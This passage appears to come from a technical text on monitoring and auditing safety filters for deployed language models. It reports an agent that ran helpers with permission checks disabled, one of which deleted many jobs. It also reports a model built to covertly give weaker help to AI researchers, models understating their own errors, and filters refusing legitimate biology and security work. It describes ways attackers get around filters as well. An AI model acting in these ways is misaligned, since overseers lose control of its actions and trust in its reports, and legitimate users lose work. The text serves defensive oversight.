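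Limits per account reduce the number of attempts a user gets. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a user with 100 attempts succeeds at least once about 63% of the time. If the account loses access after ten blocks, that chance falls to about 10%, though someone with ten accounts gets 100 attempts again. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon lists account enforcement among the company's safeguards.

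The limit also has to allow for false positives. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an innocent user with 1,000 exchanges has an 8% chance of at least three wrongful blocks, but almost no chance of ten. A virologist whose questions trigger the filter 2% of the time would almost certainly have at least ten over the same number of exchanges. A human review is therefore a better response to repeated blocks than an automatic ban.

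Adversarial testing is the only one of these defences that measures the filter on inputs chosen to defeat it. However, red-team results for deployed systems showed that the failure rate per attempt depends on the testers' skill and on how many attempts they make at each idea. A more informative way to compare two filters is to give equally skilled teams the same amount of time and count how many teams break each filter.

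Retraining can repair errors that testers or users have found. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reward models. If a developer divides the optimization into *k* equal stages and retrains the reward model on fresh labels before each one, the final true reward rises by

β · *d* · log *k*

Four stages add 1.39β*d* and eight add 2.08β*d*, so each doubling adds the same amount. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same throughout, which Gao and colleagues did not test. It must fail at some point, because otherwise the gain would grow without limit. By their analysis, retraining helps with outputs unlike the training data but doesn't reduce the loss from ordinary random error.

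Filters need fixing quickly because users share attacks that work. If an attack gets 200 violations a day past the filter, blocking it after two days instead of fourteen prevents 2,400 violations. But a quick fix trained on a handful of examples may catch only those wordings, or start flagging harmless outputs that resemble them. The developer should test the new version on fresh variants of the attack and on ordinary traffic, then set its threshold again before release.

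## Checking the filter once it is in use

A filter that passed every test before release can get worse afterwards, because its users, the model whose outputs it scores and the policy it enforces all change. A new version should run in shadow mode before it blocks anything, as Anthropic's probe-based filter did for a month. If an older filter is already running, reviewers can compare the two by reading only the outputs on which the filters disagree. For example, if each filter flags 500 outputs a day and 400 of those are flagged by both, reading the other 200 is enough to find out which filter makes fewer mistakes.

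Shadow mode can't show whether users would reword their requests or complain after a block, because it doesn't block anything. It makes sense to turn on blocking for a small share of traffic first and compare the rates of retries and complaints there with those in the rest.

### Finding the violations that got through

If reviewers read only the outputs that the filter flagged, they learn its precision but never see the violations it missed. A filter that catches 90% of violations can have the same precision as one that catches 20%. Retraining on the flagged outputs doesn't help much, since the filter already catches them.

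Someone therefore has to read released outputs, and random sampling is a slow way to find violations. If 1,000,000 released outputs include 200 violations, a random sample of 2,000 will contain no violations about two-thirds of the time. A stratified audit splits the outputs by score and samples the high-scoring group much more heavily.

| Released outputs | Number | Reviewed | Violations found | Estimated total | 95% range |
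|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scored | 10,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 200 | about 120 to 310 |
| All others | 990,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 to about 3,000 |

The audit estimates violations among the near misses fairly well but reveals almost nothing about the number in the lower group, because each output sampled from that group stands for 990. Suppose the filter also caught 800 violations. Its recall is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%, if the lower group has no violations, but about 20% if that group has 3,000. One harmless output mislabeled as a violation in the lower sample would add 990 violations to the estimate, so a second reviewer should check any violation found there.

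Lowering the upper limit from 3,000 to 300 by random sampling takes about 10,000 reviews with no violations. A team that reviews 1,000 outputs a week could pool ten weeks of samples if the traffic stayed much the same.

A second score can narrow the range faster if its errors are independent of the first score's. Say the developer runs a different kind of classifier on the lower group. It flags 1,000 outputs, and reviewers find 30 violations among them. To estimate how many it missed, the developer runs it on the violations already known from flags and audits. If it catches 60% of those, and is just as good at finding violations in the lower group, then

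violations in the lower group ≈ 30 / 0.6 = 50

Biologists call this method capture–recapture and use it to count animals. Here it puts the filter's recall at 800 out of 1,050, or 76%.

The assumption of equal recall is probably too generous, because a violation that one classifier misses is often hard for others to detect. The 20 violations from the upper group provide a rough check, since the filter missed those too. If the second classifier catches only 8 of them, its recall on missed violations looks closer to 40%, and the estimate rises to 75. Even with 10% recall, the estimate would be 300, a tenth of the limit from random reading. The random sample is still worth continuing, because its limit doesn't depend on what either classifier can detect.

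In practice, monitors can check only a small fraction of traffic. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists the rates at which two monitors check the company's internal traffic for misbehaviour by its models. The rates range from every completion for one kind of agent traffic to 0.02% for traffic that fits no other category. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all occurred on traffic sampled at 0.2%. If a model took 100 bad actions and each was sampled independently at that rate, there would be an 82% chance that the monitor checked none of them.

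Auditors also need the text of the exchanges. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* says that since June 9, 2026, the company's policy has been to keep prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days, even for organizations that had zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) then offered an alternative system that stores the data in the customer's cloud, and let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 without retention until the system was ready. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the system entered public beta in November. It looks for misuse spread over many requests, which a filter that scores one exchange at a time can't detect.

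### When the number of flags changes

Audits take days or weeks, but the developer can count flags immediately. If a filter averages 500 flags a day and the flags are independent, chance alone makes the daily count vary by about √500, or 22. A count of 600 is above the average by more than four times that amount. Chance would produce such a day roughly once in 100,000 days, so the developer should look for another explanation.

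Flags come in clusters because users retry. If the 500 flags come from 125 users who trigger four each, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 45, and a day with 600 flags will occur by chance every couple of months. Counting flagged users instead of flags mostly avoids this. The developer should also divide by traffic, since a 20% increase in traffic would by itself raise the expected count from 500 to 600.

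Small changes in the daily number of flags are easier to detect over longer periods. A rise from 500 to 520 flags a day is too small to notice on one day, but over 30 days it adds 600 flags to an expected total of 15,000, which normally varies by only about 122.

A steady count of flags can hide a serious change, because most flags are false. At a precision of 8%, 500 flags include 40 violations. If violations doubled, the total would rise only to about 540, which is within two standard deviations, but confirmed violations would rise from 40 to 80, which is easy to notice. A developer should therefore track confirmed violations separately for each kind of harm. This is easier if the filter runs several classifiers at once, each for a specific type of violation, like the one described in Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*.

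Four causes can produce the same rise in flags and call for different responses.

| Cause | Typical signs | How to check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| New users | Extra flags come from new accounts | Compute the rate for older accounts alone | Update the prevalence and the threshold |
| New model under the same probe | Probe scores jump on the release date for everyone, while guard scores barely move | Run saved conversations through both models | Refit the probe |
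| Changed policy | Reviewers label the same texts differently | Relabel an old sample under the new rules | Change the guard's instructions or retrain it |
| Attack | A few accounts send similar texts, and more of the flags are correct | Group flags by account and wording | Review the accounts and retrain on variants |

Rescoring a fixed set of saved conversations every day helps to separate these causes. If the scores change, the filter or the model has changed. If they don't, the cause is the traffic or how reviewers label it.

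The audit labels can then be used to recalibrate the scores, but each label has to be weighted by the number of outputs it represents. In the example, the weight is 10 for a label from the upper group and 990 for one from the lower group. Without the weights, violations would appear to make up 1% of released outputs (20 of 2,000), while the audit's estimate is 0.02%.

Appeals also provide labels, often good ones, because users can explain what they were working on. They can't replace the audit, though. Most people whose request fails rephrase it or give up, and attackers can appeal too, so the number of appeals is a poor estimate of the number of false positives. A reviewer who didn't make the original decision should judge each appeal without seeing the score. The cases that users win can go into a set of permitted outputs that every later version of the filter has to release.

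### When the model reviews its own conversation

Zhang and colleagues describe how Anthropic gets a second score on its traffic by having Claude assess each conversation it has just had. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude writes whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence reason. Because the conversation is still cached, Claude doesn't need to process it again. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the added compute at under 2%.

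On Claude Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, these assessments flagged 94% of the high-priority conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 78% of all the conversations it had flagged. A 1% rate is too high for automatic blocking but less of a problem for finding abusive accounts. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic groups the flags by organization every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to its safety team. If false flags were independent, an innocent account with 20 conversations a day would get three or more flags on about one day in 1,000. An account with 20 violations would get about 16 flags.

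The method has found misuse that other tools missed. 凤凰网 also reports that the method found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, it exposed a group using Claude Code to automate investment scams.

Recall at the same false-positive rate rose with model size, from about 16% for the smallest of four sizes to 96% for the largest. Removing all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data hardly lowered recall on those subjects, so the model seems to rely on a general understanding of harm. That would be an advantage over a probe trained on a fixed list of violations.

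These recall figures depend on how good the reference classifier is. Training may make shared errors more likely because Claude learned from assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and was rewarded for giving similar priorities. Human labels on a random sample of conversations would be a better test.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a prompt that gets the model to give a harmful answer may also get it to review that answer favourably. A small guard model understands less, but it is isolated from whatever influenced the main model. Consistent with this objection, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54% when Anthropic tested the assessments as a live block. 凤凰网 attributes the weak result to feedback, because a blocked attacker knows which request failed and can try another. Some of those later attempts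 may have worked by misleading the model in both its answer and its review, so we can't separate the two explanations using these success rates.

Silent monitoring removes the feedback but not the shared weakness. O’Shei expects companies to keep independent controls alongside the self-assessment, which seems right.

Changes in a model's self-reports are also hard to interpret. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) compared how often 12 models reported reading too much into information about a user with how often an outside judge found that they had. The models that reported the fewest such errors tended to have the most according to the judge, with a rank correlation of −0.60, although with so few models the interval runs from −0.90 to just above zero. Qwen3-8B put its own rate at 13.0%, and the judge put it at 48.7%. The paper suggests that some models apply a stricter standard to their own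 outputs. So if Anthropic's flags fell after a model upgrade, misuse might have fallen or the new model might be more lenient. Running an unrelated classifier on a sample of conversations from before and after the upgrade would help to tell which.

### Traffic that the filter never reads

No score can catch a violation in traffic that bypasses the filter, and an attacker who finds an unfiltered route doesn't need a jailbreak.

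Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed a gap of this kind. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk with its models and rate the answers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people had this access, and that outside vendors had vetted them, often with weak screening. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and the logging of flags, so nothing reached a reviewer.

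Anthropic later prompted Claude Sonnet 5 to classify every message that people had sent in those exchanges, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from planned red-teaming. The company found no worrying misuse in the 62. That is reassuring, but the classifier may have missed some misuse. It read the contractors' messages and not the answers, and a harmful answer can follow a prompt that looks harmless.

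A simple count of flags could have exposed the gap much earlier. The 1,197 transcripts average between three and four a day over eleven months. Red-teaming comes in bursts, so a quiet week would have meant little, but several months without a flag should have triggered an alert. The developer has to keep a separate count for each route to the model, since a route with no flags hardly changes the overall total. Two further checks don't depend on flags. The developer can compare the number of outputs each route served with the number the filter scored, and can send a few known violations down every route each day to confirm that the filter blocks them.

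thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees with the company that the main worry is other mistakes like this one, and adds that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have gone around them. The same report describes another case, as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* recounts. An employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started others with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of it from the deletion. It believes that the agent made an honest mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

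### What false blocks cost, and the remedies

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it put safety first and used a very broad biology filter. A reporter for Understanding AI asked the model "What is protein?", and the system switched to a weaker model (*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*). *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries so that it could release the model for other uses while it refined the classifier.

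In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. If the new version still catches everything it should, at least that share of the earlier fallbacks was unnecessary. But Anthropic says only that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, so some of the reduction may have come from lower recall. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback, which Anthropic says makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research.

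Security work has the same difficulty, because defenders need to handle malware and exploits. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes how Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, tried to investigate a breach in July 2026 with its usual cloud model, but the model refused the forensic work. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which has downloadable weights and fewer restrictions, but lost time. The refusal may have come from the model's training rather than from a filter, but a filter could cause the same delay. Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to have a replacement ready.

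In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in a product they maintain. It found one, but the safeguards stopped it from fixing the problem, and GLM 5.3, a model with open weights, fixed it instead. The post argues that criminals can use such models without asking anyone. This objection to safeguards is strong if open models are good enough for an attack, but weaker if only the restricted model can do what the attacker needs.

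At launch, Fable 5 was to give weaker help with developing frontier language models without telling the user. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's apology for making "the wrong tradeoff" and its promise to make the safeguards visible. Hidden interventions also undermine the checks described above, because users can't appeal a decision they don't know about.

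In a passage that Willison criticized, Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, around 30% of their requests would be affected. They probably send more than average, which would lower that share, but a low overall rate can still disrupt a few organizations heavily.

Developers have two main remedies. The first is to send flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's promise to tell users whenever this happens. By August the fallback for biology had changed from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Because a false flag then does less harm to the user, the threshold can be lower. If a fallback is a tenth as bad as a refusal, the threshold in the earlier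 example falls from a probability of 0.001 to about 0.0001. This remedy only works if the weaker model can't provide the dangerous help, and it does little for a researcher who needs the stronger one.

The second remedy is verified access, which loosens the filter for people who show that they have a legitimate reason. Anthropic has such programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. The statistical case for them is that violations may be rarer among verified users. If they are ten times rarer, the developer can subtract 2.3 from the logit of each of those users' outputs, and the same threshold then blocks fewer of them. The engineer at ./techtipsy objected that the cybersecurity program requires a wait of several business days, an identity document and the loss of any exemption from data retention, with no promise of approval.

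The retention condition is the easiest of these to defend because verification can fail. Anthropic has seen attackers use credentials stolen from its business customers, and it concluded that before April 2026 a malicious actor could probably have got a job at one of its contractors' vendors. The wait is harder to justify for someone in the middle of a breach, so security teams would do better to apply before they need access.
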